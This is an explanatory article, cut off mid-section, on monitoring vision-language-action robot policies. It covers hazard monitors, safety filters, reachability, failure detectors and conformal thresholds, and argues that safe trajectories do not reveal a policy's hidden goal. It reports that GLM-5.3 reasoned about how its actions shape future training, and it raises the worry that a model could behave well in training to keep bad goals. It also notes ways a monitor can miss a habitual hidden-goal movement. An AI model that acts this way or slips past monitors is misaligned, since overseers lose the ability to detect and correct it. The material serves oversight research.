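# Monitoring robot policies for hazards and for hidden goals when they never put their goals into words

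## Robot policies that act without words, and what a monitor can ask of them

A robot policy is a function that maps a robot's sensor readings to its next motor commands. Engineers used to write these functions by hand. Many now train them instead, mostly on recordings of people steering robots through ordinary tasks. A leading kind of trained policy is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Developers build a VLA by taking a neural network trained on images and text and adapting it to turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Google DeepMind's latest robot model, which Parada (2026) introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, is a VLA.

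A monitor is a second system that runs alongside the policy and checks the robot while it works. Many monitors check for physical hazards, such as an arm about to hit a person or a cup about to spill. It is harder to build a monitor that can tell what the robot's movements are for. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) write nothing before they act, so an overseer has no text to read, as it often would with a chatbot.

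### One control cycle

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is convenient to follow through a cycle. The model, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Roughly 4 billion form the backbone, a vision-language model that processes images and text. Another 860 million form the "action expert", a smaller network that produces the movement.

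At the start of a cycle, the backbone receives up to four camera images (from the front, each wrist and sometimes the rear), a few older frames from the same cameras, the positions of the robot's joints, and the instruction. It converts these inputs into internal activity, which consists of long lists of numbers. The action expert turns those numbers into an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands. In π0.7, a chunk holds 50 commands, each a target for the joints or gripper, and a simple controller drives the motors toward each target in turn. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before the software runs the policy again with new images.

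Most of the robots in these experiments execute 50 commands a second, so a full chunk covers one second of movement, and a new query goes out every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a two-minute chore takes 240 to 400 queries. One heavier pair of arms runs at 20 commands a second, with 0.75 or 1.25 seconds between queries. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, from first observation to last action, and the trace is the record of states and actions that a monitor sees during it.

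Chunks exist because large networks are slow. At 50 commands a second, each command lasts 20 milliseconds. π0, an earlier model in the same family, needs 76 milliseconds to generate its actions on a fast consumer graphics card, according to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026). A robot that queried π0 for every command would spend most of its time waiting. With chunks, it can keep carrying out old commands while the computer generates the next ones, and Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. The robot is therefore always acting on slightly outdated observations, but the chunk also gives a monitor a preview of commands the robot has not yet carried out.

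To produce a chunk, π0.7 and many of its contemporaries use a method called flow matching. During training, the developers take a chunk *A* from a demonstration and a block of random noise *ε* of the same size, and mix the two in some proportion *τ* between 0 and 1:

*A*<sub>τ</sub> = (1 − *τ*)*ε* + *τA*

At *τ* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *τ* = 1 it is the demonstrated movement. The network receives the mixture along with the backbone's numbers and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. On the robot, the network starts from fresh noise and takes a few small steps in the directions it predicts to produce a usable chunk. π0.7 takes five steps. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which extends the approach to 552 billion parameters, takes four, and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) gives ten as the default for three other models. The backbone runs once per chunk,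 while the smaller action network runs at every step.

### Where the words are, when there are any

A reasoning language model writes out intermediate text, its chain of thought, before it answers. A flow-matching policy also has intermediate steps, but they are half-finished chunks of the coming movement, in the same motor units as the final output. They show roughly where the arm is going but not why. OpenVLA, an older policy, generates its output one token at a time, as a language model does. But Mahato and Ren (2026) explain in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* that these tokens encode motor commands, so they contain no reasons either. *CT-VAM* (2026) removes raw language from the control loop and gives the policy only images, readings of the robot's own position and a compact code for the task.

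Writing text also slows a policy down. *InstructVLA* (2025) reports 3.50 queries a second when the model produced only actions and 2.51 when it also wrote text every 20 steps, a drop of more than a quarter.

Many robot systems still put a language model above the controller. A separate high-level policy can give π0.7 its next subtask in words, such as "open the fridge door". In *RoboQuest* (2026), a single model writes the subtask and then produces one second of movement to go with it. A monitor can read this text, but a subtask names a step without giving the reason for it, and the arm may do something else.

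In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a VLA to write short plans between stretches of movement. In one example, the model was told to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. It wrote that it now needed to pick up the soup, but the gripper closed on the cream cheese. On tasks like those in training, the written plans were right every time, and most failures came from the part of the model that generates actions. Wu and colleagues treat these failures as a lack of skill. To correct them, they sample several candidate movements, simulate each one, and have another vision-language model pick the movement whose outcome best fits the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. Because the method judges movements against the written plan, it would not help if the plan itself were misleading.

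Text can also match an action without helping to produce it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from "faithful" reasoning, which reflects the process that selects the action. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 samples, before and after a round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The later version often came closer to the expert's path even where its written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse. This pattern was weak, and an annotator's judgements of quality are thin evidence for a general claim. Their stricter definition of faithfulness is more useful here because it provides a decisive test. If "keep lane" is replaced with "turn right" in the model's text and the planned path still goes straight, the text was not controlling the path.

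Ordinary performance figures don't show how much a policy's written subtasks affect its movements. *RoboQuest* reports an action error of 0.00436 when the policy works from its own written subtask and 0.00434 when it works from the correct one. The errors could be this close because the policy's subtasks were nearly always right or because the wording hardly affects the movement.

### What readable reasoning adds

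Despite these doubts, text is useful to a monitor, as a recent example from a language model with no robot attached shows. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned about its own training. It considered that developers might use its present outputs to train future models, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing transcripts of standard behavioural tests for the safety lab Apollo Research. They had not tried to elicit the reasoning, and it appeared in test environments that mentioned neither training nor future models.

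GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman think the habit probably grew out of reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well throughout training, keep its goals intact, and act on them afterwards.

A model that values good behavior for its own sake and a model that behaves well to protect its goals from training can act identically in the same test, so actions alone might not have shown the researchers which one they had. The written reasoning gave them a hypothesis they had not been looking for. It may not faithfully explain why the model acted, and they would need other experiments to find out, but they knew what to test. A wordless robot policy that behaved well for a bad reason would leave no written reasoning to suggest such a hypothesis.

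### The tins and the mug

Suppose a user asks a kitchen robot, whose policy writes no reasoning, to put two food tins in a basket. The robot reaches over the tins, picks up a mug behind them and carries it to a shelf across the room. It moves smoothly and slowly and touches nobody.

The hazard question is whether the robot was ever near a physically dangerous state. Designers first declare a failure set, the states that the robot must never reach, such as a gripper pressed against someone's hand. A hazard monitor then checks whether the robot's state, or the path it is on, comes close to any of them. A hazard monitor that also replaces the unsafe action is called a safety filter. The robot is never near a failure state while it moves the mug to the shelf, so the monitor correctly raises no alarm.

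The intent question is what outcome the behaviour serves. "Intent" is shorthand here and implies nothing about consciousness. The instructed goal of putting tins in the basket poorly explains why a mug ended up on a shelf, but there are several other possible explanations. The policy may have mistaken the mug for a tin. It may have ignored the instruction and repeated a habit. Ai and colleagues note that when a robot always does the same thing in a given scene, a model trained on that data will often ignore what the user says. Or the policy may have a hidden goal, an outcome that organises its behaviour and that its users neither asked for nor know about. Training could have produced such a goal by accidentally rewarding the wrong thing, or an attacker could have planted it.

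Intent evidence is any observation that makes one goal a more likely explanation of the policy's behavior than another. The single rollout with the mug is strong evidence against "fill the basket" as a description of what the policy was doing, but it does very little to distinguish a mistake from a hidden goal, since both can produce the same path.

In this version, the robot acts on the mug instead of doing its task, so the basket is empty and the user will notice. A failure detector, a monitor that estimates whether a rollout will fail at its task, also has a fair chance of catching the problem, even without a theory of what the robot was doing instead.

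Suppose the robot now puts both tins in the basket first and then carries the mug to the shelf. The task is done, so the failure detector has nothing to detect, and the hazard monitor has no more to report than before. If the policy pursues another goal while completing the task, that goal shows up only in movements the task did not need. This extra movement may be small. It may also have nothing to do with a hidden goal, because people who demonstrate tasks for robots tidy things away as they go, and a policy that copies them will do the same.

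### Scoring a detector

Suppose a monitor gives every rollout a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Four bad rollouts score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. Five good ones score 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the monitor flags everything above 0.5, it catches three of the four bad rollouts, a detection rate of 75%, and wrongly flags one of the five good ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all the bad rollouts but also doubles the false-alarm rate to 40%.

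The AUC (AUROC in some papers) is the chance that a randomly chosen bad rollout scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so it doesn't depend on a threshold. The example contains 20 pairs of one bad and one good rollout. The bad rollout scores higher in 16 of them, so the AUC is 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

A monitor can have a respectable AUC and a high detection rate and still be unusable when bad rollouts are rare. If four of 1,000 daily rollouts are bad, the monitor at the first threshold catches three of them and raises about 199 false alarms. Mahato and Ren found a similar problem in an experiment. They trained a small classifier on OpenVLA's internal activity to recognise the moments just before a failure, and within failed runs it ranked those moments above earlier ones with an AUC of 0.972. Yet when they set the threshold so that only 5% of scores on undisturbed runs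 exceeded it, the classifier still raised 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run. Some of those warnings may have been justified, because OpenVLA often fails even when undisturbed, but few operators would tolerate three interruptions per task.

All of these measures also depend on what the researchers count as bad. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, tested a common safety check, a limit on how fast the commands change, on a simulated two-armed robot transferring a cube. The robot failed in 19 of 50 attempts. The check predicted those failures barely better than chance (AUC 0.52), because the policy was choosing wrong actions that looked physically valid. The same check could be an excellent guard against excessive speed, and it would score well on a test that labelled rollouts by speed.

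The mug example has the same problem. A test of hazard monitors would label both versions good. A test of failure detectors would label the version with the empty basket bad and the one with the full basket good. If carrying off the mug was a hidden goal, only a test that labels rollouts by their goal would label both bad, and whoever builds that test has to know the goal in advance.

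## How monitors of states and trajectories work

A hazard monitor starts from a failure set, while a failure detector usually relies instead on recordings of successful attempts, sometimes with failed ones alongside. The detector raises an alarm when a new attempt looks wrong by comparison. Both compute a number at each moment and act when it crosses a threshold, so understanding any of these monitors requires knowing what goes into its number.

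### A hand moving toward a person

Suppose a robot's hand is moving at 1 m/s straight toward a person 0.5 m away. The motors can slow it by at most 2 m/s², and the designers require a gap of at least 0.1 m. The failure set contains every state with a smaller gap. The hand is still well outside this set, but a monitor that waited for the gap to shrink to 0.1 m would act too late, because the hand needs 0.25 m to stop from this speed.

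Some states therefore lie outside the failure set but lead into it whatever the robot does next. The unsafe set consists of these states and the failure set together. Everything else forms the largest set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure. For a hand at distance *d* and speed *v*, with maximum braking *a*, one formula shows which side of the edge it is on:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*) − 0.1

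The middle term is the stopping distance, so *h* is the distance to spare if the hand brakes as hard as it can from now on. Here *h* = 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.1 = 0.15 m. The robot can still avoid failure if *h* is positive, but not if it is negative.

A least-restrictive filter passes the policy's commands through unchanged while *h* is positive and takes over only when *h* reaches zero. Here the hand travels another 0.15 m at full speed, which takes 0.15 seconds. The filter then brakes at the maximum rate for half a second, and the hand stops exactly 0.1 m from the person. Real designs intervene slightly earlier to allow for delays and numerical errors.

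### Reachability

School physics is enough to find *h* for a hand on a straight line. For more complicated machines, engineers use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the unsafe set from a description of the failure set and a model of how the robot moves. The description takes the form of a margin function ℓ(*s*), which is negative when the state *s* is in the failure set. For the hand, ℓ is simply *d* − 0.1. The model *f*(*s*, *u*) gives the next state after a command *u*. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, define the value of a state by this equation:

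*V*(*s*) = min{ ℓ(*s*), max<sub>*u*</sub> *V*(*f*(*s*, *u*)) }

*V*(*s*) is the smallest margin the robot will have from state *s* onward if it always chooses the safest command. The equation takes a minimum because a later recovery does not undo a collision. A computer can solve it by starting with *V* = ℓ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side until the values settle. With each pass, *V* accounts for failures one time step further ahead.

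For the approaching hand, the safest choice is full braking and the gap is smallest when the hand stops, so *V* equals *h*. The equation also yields a fallback controller, which always picks the command that gives the highest *V* at the next step. A least-restrictive filter switches to this fallback when *V* nears zero.

The difficulty is the amount of computation. Dividing each state variable into 100 values gives a grid of 10,000 cells for the hand, which has only a distance and a speed. An arm with seven joints has a position and a speed for each joint, so the same grid would have 10<sup>28</sup> cells. For such robots, researchers train a neural network to approximate *V*, but they lose the mathematical guarantee of an exact solution.

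### Barrier functions

A least-restrictive filter does nothing until the last moment and then brakes at full strength. A control barrier function acts more smoothly by limiting how fast the spare distance *h* may shrink. For the hand, one such rule requires the rate of change of *h* to be at least −2*h*.

The distance *d* falls at the rate *v*. Braking at *u* lowers the speed, which shortens the stopping distance by (*v*/*a*)*u* each second. Together these give:

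d*h*/d*t* = −*v* + (*v*/*a*)*u* = −1 + 0.5*u*

The rule requires this to be at least −2 × 0.15 = −0.3, so the hand must brake at 1.4 m/s² or more. The least-restrictive filter would not brake yet. At 1 m/s, the barrier rule starts to require braking when the person is 0.85 m away, where *h* is 0.5, and it requires the full 2 m/s² when *h* reaches zero. The factor of 2 is a design choice, and a larger factor would let the hand brake later and harder.

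Among the commands that satisfy the rule, the filter selects the one closest to what the policy proposed. If the policy was already braking at 1.6 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

The calculation uses a distance, a speed, a braking limit and a required gap. It does not use what the hand is holding or where the hand is taking it. A tin on its way to the basket and a mug on its way to the shelf both give *h* = 0.15 m and the same minimum braking. The object's weight would matter if it reduced *a*, but its identity and destination still would not. This makes filters convenient, because one filter can guard many policies without a description of their tasks.

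### Learning hazards from images

A spill is harder to write as a formula than a gap. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy built a filter that learns this kind of hazard from camera images. They first trained a world model, a network that compresses images into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state will change after a command. People then labelled images as "spilled" or "not spilled", and a classifier trained on those labels served as the margin function. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then approximated *V* by training on the world model's predictions, so this stage caused no further real spills.

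One test of the method used a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. Of the 250 states from which the exact solution could avoid a collision, the image-based filter avoided a collision from 240. A comparable filter with direct access to the car's true position did so from 246.

In the next test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to push or tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one 28-step sequence, the classifier flagged failure only at the end, when the red blocks had fallen, but the value function turned negative at step 14, when they had just begun to tip. Over 50 starting positions, the unfiltered policy toppled a red block 36% of the time, and the filter lowered this to 20%.

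For the hardware tests, Nakamura and colleagues had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 lifts without spills and 150 with spills. To get a policy that spilled often, they trained one on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal or the filter, this policy spilled in 73.4% of 15 lifts, often losing around 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 26.4%. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet, and the fourth lost 24% of the contents. The filter did not worsen the performance of a better-trained policy, which spilled one sweet in 15 lifts both with and without it.

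The same filter worked on Skittles bags of other colours and on a table covered with black cloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the image encoder treated the M&M's bags as similar to Skittles bags, while the part of the model that predicts movement had only learned how a Skittles bag behaves. If so, the filter could recognise a spill but was poor at predicting what would cause one.

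Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. When the researchers trained the car's world model on data without right turns, the filter marked states as unsafe if the only escape was to the right. They say the method can protect only against outcomes the world model can predict, and that their implementation has no formal guarantee.

Preventing a spill is also easier if the robot never lifts the bag. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, found that the least-restrictive filter often kept the robot from lifting it, and they replaced the filter with a barrier rule. Because a robot issues commands at fixed intervals, their rule applies at each step, and the value after each command must be at least a fraction *α* of the value before it. For the approaching hand at 50 commands a second, *α* would be about 0.96, so *h* could drop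 from 0.15 m to about 0.144 m in one command.

A barrier rule needs a value function that changes gradually, so that it can rank one command as slightly safer than another. With a classifier that jumps from "safe" to "spilled", nearly every command looks equally safe until the end, so the researchers added a training penalty that smoothed the classifier's output. They also trained the value function on commands from the task policy, since the original method had trained it mostly on cautious ones. On the robot, the filter could score 7,600 candidate commands in about 10 milliseconds.

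The robot ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the policy spilled in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. The least-restrictive filter prevented every spill, but the robot failed to lift the bag in 62% of trials, so success stayed at 38%. The barrier filter also prevented every spill, and success rose to 80%.

### Detecting failure from the motion alone

A robot can fail without coming near anything dangerous. It may close its gripper on air or hesitate in front of a drawer until time runs out. Because designers cannot list all the ways this can happen, many failure detectors look instead for a property that successful attempts share.

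Speed is an obvious candidate for monitoring because deployment software often checks it already. Gupta used SafeContract, a toolkit that reads only the commands, to compare speed checks with other measures on three policies. Those measures included jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes, and the rate of direction reversals, which is the share of commands in which a joint's value changes sign from one step to the next. Each entry below is the AUC for predicting that an attempt would fail.

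| Policy and simulated task | Speed violations | Jerk | Direction reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT, pushing a T-shaped block | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Diffusion Policy, pushing the same block | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| ACT, passing a cube between two arms | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

Reversals predicted failure for all three policies, probably because a robot that keeps changing direction is making little progress. Jerk predicted failure well only for VQ-BeT, which builds its movements from a fixed set of learned pieces and tends to jump between them. Diffusion Policy gradually refines noise into a movement, much as flow matching does, and its failures were smoother and included more stalling. The speed score for Diffusion Policy was below 0.5 because successful attempts involved larger, less hesitant movements, which broke the speed limit slightly more often.

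These results come from 100 attempts at the block task and 50 at the cube task, all in simulation. ACT was tested on a different task from the other two policies, so differences between its row and theirs may come from the task as well as the policy. The measure treats steady movement as normal, and Gupta notes that no monitor that reads only actions can detect a valid movement toward the wrong target.

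### Comparing one chunk with the next

If a policy produces action chunks, a monitor can also compare consecutive chunks where they overlap. If a chunk contains 50 commands and the robot carries out 25 before the next query, the last 25 commands of the old chunk cover the same time steps as the first 25 of the new one. A policy that is working well should give similar commands for those steps in both chunks.

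Comparing the two versions can mislead when there are several good ways to do a task. A policy that is working well might go left around an obstacle in one sample and right in the next. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a detector called STAC that handles this by drawing many chunks at each query. It measures the statistical distance between the old and new collections over the commands where they overlap, and adds up these distances as the rollout continues. The distance is small if both collections contain the same mixture of left and right, and it grows when the policy's range of plans keeps changing.

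STAC treats behaviour as normal when a policy sticks to its plans, so it can miss failures in which the policy sticks to a bad plan. It judged 96% of rollouts correctly when two simulated mobile robots had to close a box. Unfamiliar conditions in that test often made the robots move erratically, which STAC is well suited to detect. On tests where robots mostly stalled or drifted off course in a consistent way, it detected only 44% of failures.

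*ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra computation of drawing many chunks by using the single chunk that the policy already produces. Its detector computes two numbers, the overall size of the latest chunk and the average squared difference between the overlapping commands. A small network trained on successful and failed rollouts then estimates the probability of failure from these numbers, the time elapsed and a description of the task.

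ActProbe reached an average AUC of 0.758 across nine tests using only the first quarter of each rollout. Huang and colleagues then tested it on a humanoid robot with two new picking tasks, after training it only on simulated rollouts of a different arm. It judged 6 of 12 attempts correctly on one task and 5 of 12 on the other, about what chance would give, though the two detectors they compared it with did worse.

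ActProbe uses chunk size, but a threshold learned on one policy may mean something different on another. Huang and colleagues associate success with small, smooth commands and failure with oversized corrections, whereas Gupta's successful Diffusion Policy attempts had larger movements than the failed ones.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Many of these detectors use conformal calibration, which sets the alarm threshold from successful rollouts and limits the rate of false alarms.

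Suppose the developers have 19 successful rollouts and will accept false alarms on 10% of successful ones. They record the highest score in each rollout and use the 18th smallest of these 19 values as the threshold. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any rank among the 20 values. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 20. In general, with *n* successful rollouts and an accepted false-alarm rate *α*, the threshold is the *k*th smallest of the highest scores, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

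Conformal calibration on each rollout's highest score limits false alarms per rollout, which is much stricter than limiting them per moment. Mahato and Ren's OpenVLA probe limited them only per moment, and a long episode contains many moments, which helps explain its 3.32 warnings per clean episode.

A constant threshold can still fit poorly, because scores often change with the phase of the task. For example, reaching across an empty table may always produce a lower score than closing the gripper. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a threshold that varies over time. At each moment, it equals the average score of successful rollouts at that moment plus an allowance. The allowance is calibrated so that the entire score curve of a new successful rollout should stay below the threshold with the target probability.

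With ten calibration rollouts, the number Agia had for a real chair-pushing task, even a threshold set at the highest recorded score can guarantee only a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 11, or about 9%. The guarantee also assumes that new rollouts resemble the calibration rollouts, so it no longer holds if the robot moves to a different kitchen. It gives no minimum for the share of failures the detector will catch, since that would require calibration on failed rollouts as well.

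Calibration also makes the policy's habits count as normal. If the robot carried a mug to the shelf at the end of every successful calibration rollout, the scores from that movement would help set the threshold, so the detector would be unlikely to flag the movement later.

### Novelty combined with uncertainty

FIPER, which Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, raises an alarm only when the scene is unfamiliar and the policy is undecided. Each is a warning sign, but either can occur without a failure. Policies often cope with a new tablecloth or a slightly larger block, and a policy trained on demonstrations in which people hesitate may hesitate too and still succeed.

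FIPER measures novelty with two small networks that receive the policy's encoding of the camera images. The first has fixed random parameters, and the second is trained to reproduce the first's output on successful rollouts. The training doesn't make their outputs match elsewhere, so the difference between them tends to grow as scenes become less familiar.

To measure uncertainty, FIPER draws a batch of action chunks and estimates their entropy, which measures how widely they scatter. Entropy works better here than variance. If half the chunks go left around an obstacle and half go right, the variance is large even though the policy has two clear plans, while the entropy stays low because the chunks form two tight groups. FIPER sums each score over a short window of recent queries, so one odd image or brief spike in uncertainty rarely triggers an alarm.

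Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks, including folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. Its accuracy, counting successes and failures equally, averaged 0.78, with 0.66 on sorting blocks and 0.96 on pushing the chair. It caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the maximum time allowed, but it also flagged 35% of successful attempts.

That version used a time-varying threshold with no formal limit on false alarms. With a conformal threshold, which has such a limit, accuracy was the same, but FIPER caught 72% of failures, flagged 16% of successes, and raised its alarms later. Requiring both signs greatly reduced false alarms. When either sign alone could trigger an alarm under the first threshold, the detector caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes.

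The experiments also raised a doubt about STAC's running total. Failed attempts often last longer than successful ones, so a total that keeps growing will eventually separate the two even if it carries little information at any given moment. Römer and colleagues found that running totals could improve accuracy but considerably delayed the alarms. FIPER's short window avoids this, but under its definition of normal, a policy that heads decisively for the wrong object in a familiar kitchen should score low on both measures and so raise no alarm.

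### Judging progress from video

STAC misses failures in which the robot behaves consistently, so Agia pairs it with a vision-language model in a system called Sentinel. The model receives a series of camera frames, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. It reasons in writing about the robot's progress and then answers "ok" or "failure". The robot's policy still produces no written reasoning of its own.

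The time limit helps the model distinguish a slow robot from a stuck one, and the model needs the sequence of frames to detect change. When Agia gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, only one image from the box-closing task, it labelled every successful rollout a failure. With video, it correctly identified 91% of successful rollouts and 77% of failures.

GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, far too long to stop an arm from knocking something over. Agia accepts the delay because a stalled robot rarely needs urgent attention, and STAC can deal with erratic movement in the meantime. In the simulated tests, Sentinel caught 93% of failures, compared with 44% for STAC alone, and the false-alarm rate rose by 7%.

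The chair-pushing test on a real robot had ten successful and ten failed rollouts. STAC caught eight of the failures and the vision-language model caught nine. Each caught the failures the other missed, so together they caught all ten, with one false alarm. Twenty rollouts are too few to estimate error rates precisely.

The vision-language model classifies a rollout as normal if the robot is on schedule to complete the stated task. It has an advantage over STAC and FIPER when a policy confidently does the wrong thing, because it can compare what the robot is doing with what the user asked for.

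### Reading the policy's hidden activity

A monitor can also estimate progress from the policy's internal activity. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activity in one layer, on a VLA called π0.5. Training required only successful demonstrations. The labels in each demonstration fell evenly from 1 at the first moment to 0 at the last, so the probe learned to estimate how much of the task remained.

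On the robot, the monitor compares this estimate with a timetable. Suppose successful attempts last 40 seconds on average, so half the task should remain after 20 seconds. If the probe estimates at that point that 0.8 of the task remains, the robot is behind schedule by 0.3, and the monitor raises an alarm if that gap exceeds the threshold. It never raises an alarm because the robot is ahead of schedule.

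Bhardwaj and colleagues report an AUC of 0.788 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones. The probe adds little computation because the policy already produces the activity it reads. It counts behavior as normal if the robot is on schedule, so it should catch a robot that gets stuck but may miss one that does something unwanted without falling behind.

Other detectors learn from failed rollouts too, which makes it important to identify when the failure began. A robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and then drop it beside the bowl. If the developers label every moment of that attempt a failure, they train the detector to treat a good grasp as a sign of failure.

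Park and colleagues avoid this by labeling each rollout only as a success or a failure. Their method, Hide-and-Seek, trains a small network to score the policy's hidden activity throughout a rollout, so that the highest score in a failed rollout exceeds the highest score in a successful one. It then finds the sharpest rise in score in each failed rollout and trains the network to give higher scores after that point than before it. The alarms came close to the moments that people had marked as the start of the failure, though the network never received those markings. In Park and colleagues' tests, the method was 13.1% more accurate than a vision-language monitor and more than 2,000 times as fast.

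### Looking ahead before the robot acts

A monitor can also predict where the upcoming commands in an action chunk will lead. In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) first train a network to estimate the risk of failure from camera images. A second network takes the current image representation and the proposed chunk, and predicts the representation that will follow. The system then estimates the risk of that predicted future and raises an alarm if either the present or the future risk is too high.

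ReAP resembles a latent safety filter but learns from different labels. The filter in the Skittles experiment learned from images that people had labelled as showing a spill, whereas ReAP learns from whole attempts labelled as successes or failures. During training, its target risk score rises steadily from 0 to 1 over each failed attempt, so a high score means that the scene resembles the later part of a failed attempt, whether or not the scene is dangerous.

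Liu and colleagues compared ReAP with earlier detectors on ten simulated household tasks. The table gives some of their results, including those for SAFE-MLP, a classifier that uses the policy's hidden activity. Accuracy gives successes and failures equal weight. Alarm time is the fraction of a failed rollout that passed before the first alarm, and a missed failure counts as 1.

| Detector | OpenVLA: accuracy | OpenVLA: alarm time | π0: accuracy | π0: alarm time |
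|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | not applicable | not applicable | 0.578 | 0.235 |
| FIPER | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.866 | 0.518 |
| SAFE-MLP | 0.687 | 0.641 | 0.869 | 0.378 |
| ReAP | 0.770 | 0.326 | 0.865 | 0.395 |

STAC's score on π0 was only a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing, although it was 96% accurate on the box-closing task. It raised alarms early, but many of them must have come during successful attempts. On π0, the other three were almost equally accurate.

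On OpenVLA, the choice of monitor depends on how early the alarm is needed. FIPER was the most accurate, but its alarm came on average 81% of the way through a failed rollout, when it may be too late to help. ReAP was somewhat less accurate, but its alarm came on average about a third of the way through, early enough for a person or a fallback controller to step in.

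## Why a safe trajectory does not settle the goal

Even a hazard monitor with perfect timing would not show what the policy is trying to achieve. A theorem about safety filters suggests that stricter monitoring would not necessarily hinder a policy with the wrong goal, either.

### What a perfect filter costs a learner

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal safety filter does not make a robot worse at its task in the long run. Some engineers suspect that safety filters do, because a filter that keeps overriding a learner limits what the learner can try.

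Their setting is reinforcement learning. At each step the robot is in a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*), a number that scores the step. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

*r*<sub>0</sub> + *γr*<sub>1</sub> + *γ*²*r*<sub>2</sub> + …, with *γ* between 0 and 1

Let Ω* stand for the set of states from which the robot can still avoid failure. An action is safe if every state it could lead to lies in Ω*. A filter *φ* takes the state and the proposed action and returns the action that the robot carries out. Oh and colleagues call a filter perfect if it meets two conditions everywhere in Ω*:

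- *φ*(*s*, *a*) is a safe action, whatever the policy proposed.
- *φ*(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already safe.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every training episode starts inside Ω*. It also assumes that the robot's dynamics, the filter and the reward don't change over time, and that the reward is bounded, meaning its magnitude never exceeds a fixed limit. A few technical conditions keep the probabilities well defined.

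Three conclusions follow. The robot stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. If a policy comes within *ε* of the best return available in the filtered environment, a robot that runs it through the same filter comes within *ε* of the best return any safe policy could earn.

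The proof of this last conclusion compares two equations for *V*(*s*), the best return available from state *s*. (This *V* measures reward, unlike the safety margin that reachability methods compute.) A learner that may choose only safe actions has

*V*(*s*) = max<sub>safe *a*</sub> { *r*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* E[*V*(*s*′)] }

where *s*′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that might come next. A learner that may propose anything, but acts through the filter, has

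*V*(*s*) = max<sub>all *a*</sub> { *r*(*s*, *φ*(*s*, *a*)) + *γ* E[*V*(*s*′)] }

where *s*′ now follows from the filtered action. The filter returns only safe actions, and it can return any safe action, because the learner just has to propose it. The two maxima therefore range over the same actions, and the equations are identical.

An equation of this form has only one bounded solution. If we replace *V* on the right-hand side with each of two different functions, the largest gap between the results is at most *γ* times the largest gap between the functions, so they can't both be solutions. The best return is therefore the same for both learners. Any policy also earns the same return in the filtered environment as its filtered actions earn in the real one, since the robot carries out the same actions in each.

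Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive in circles inside a square wall. One of their filters simulated an escape manoeuvre before approving each action. It allowed no violations in five training runs of each task, and the car's final performance matched or beat that of learners without a filter. A filter that relied on a learned estimate of safety allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with no filter.

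### Two equally safe bins

The proof assumes nothing about the reward except that it is a bounded function of the state and the action. The filter is defined using the dynamics and the failure set, without the reward.

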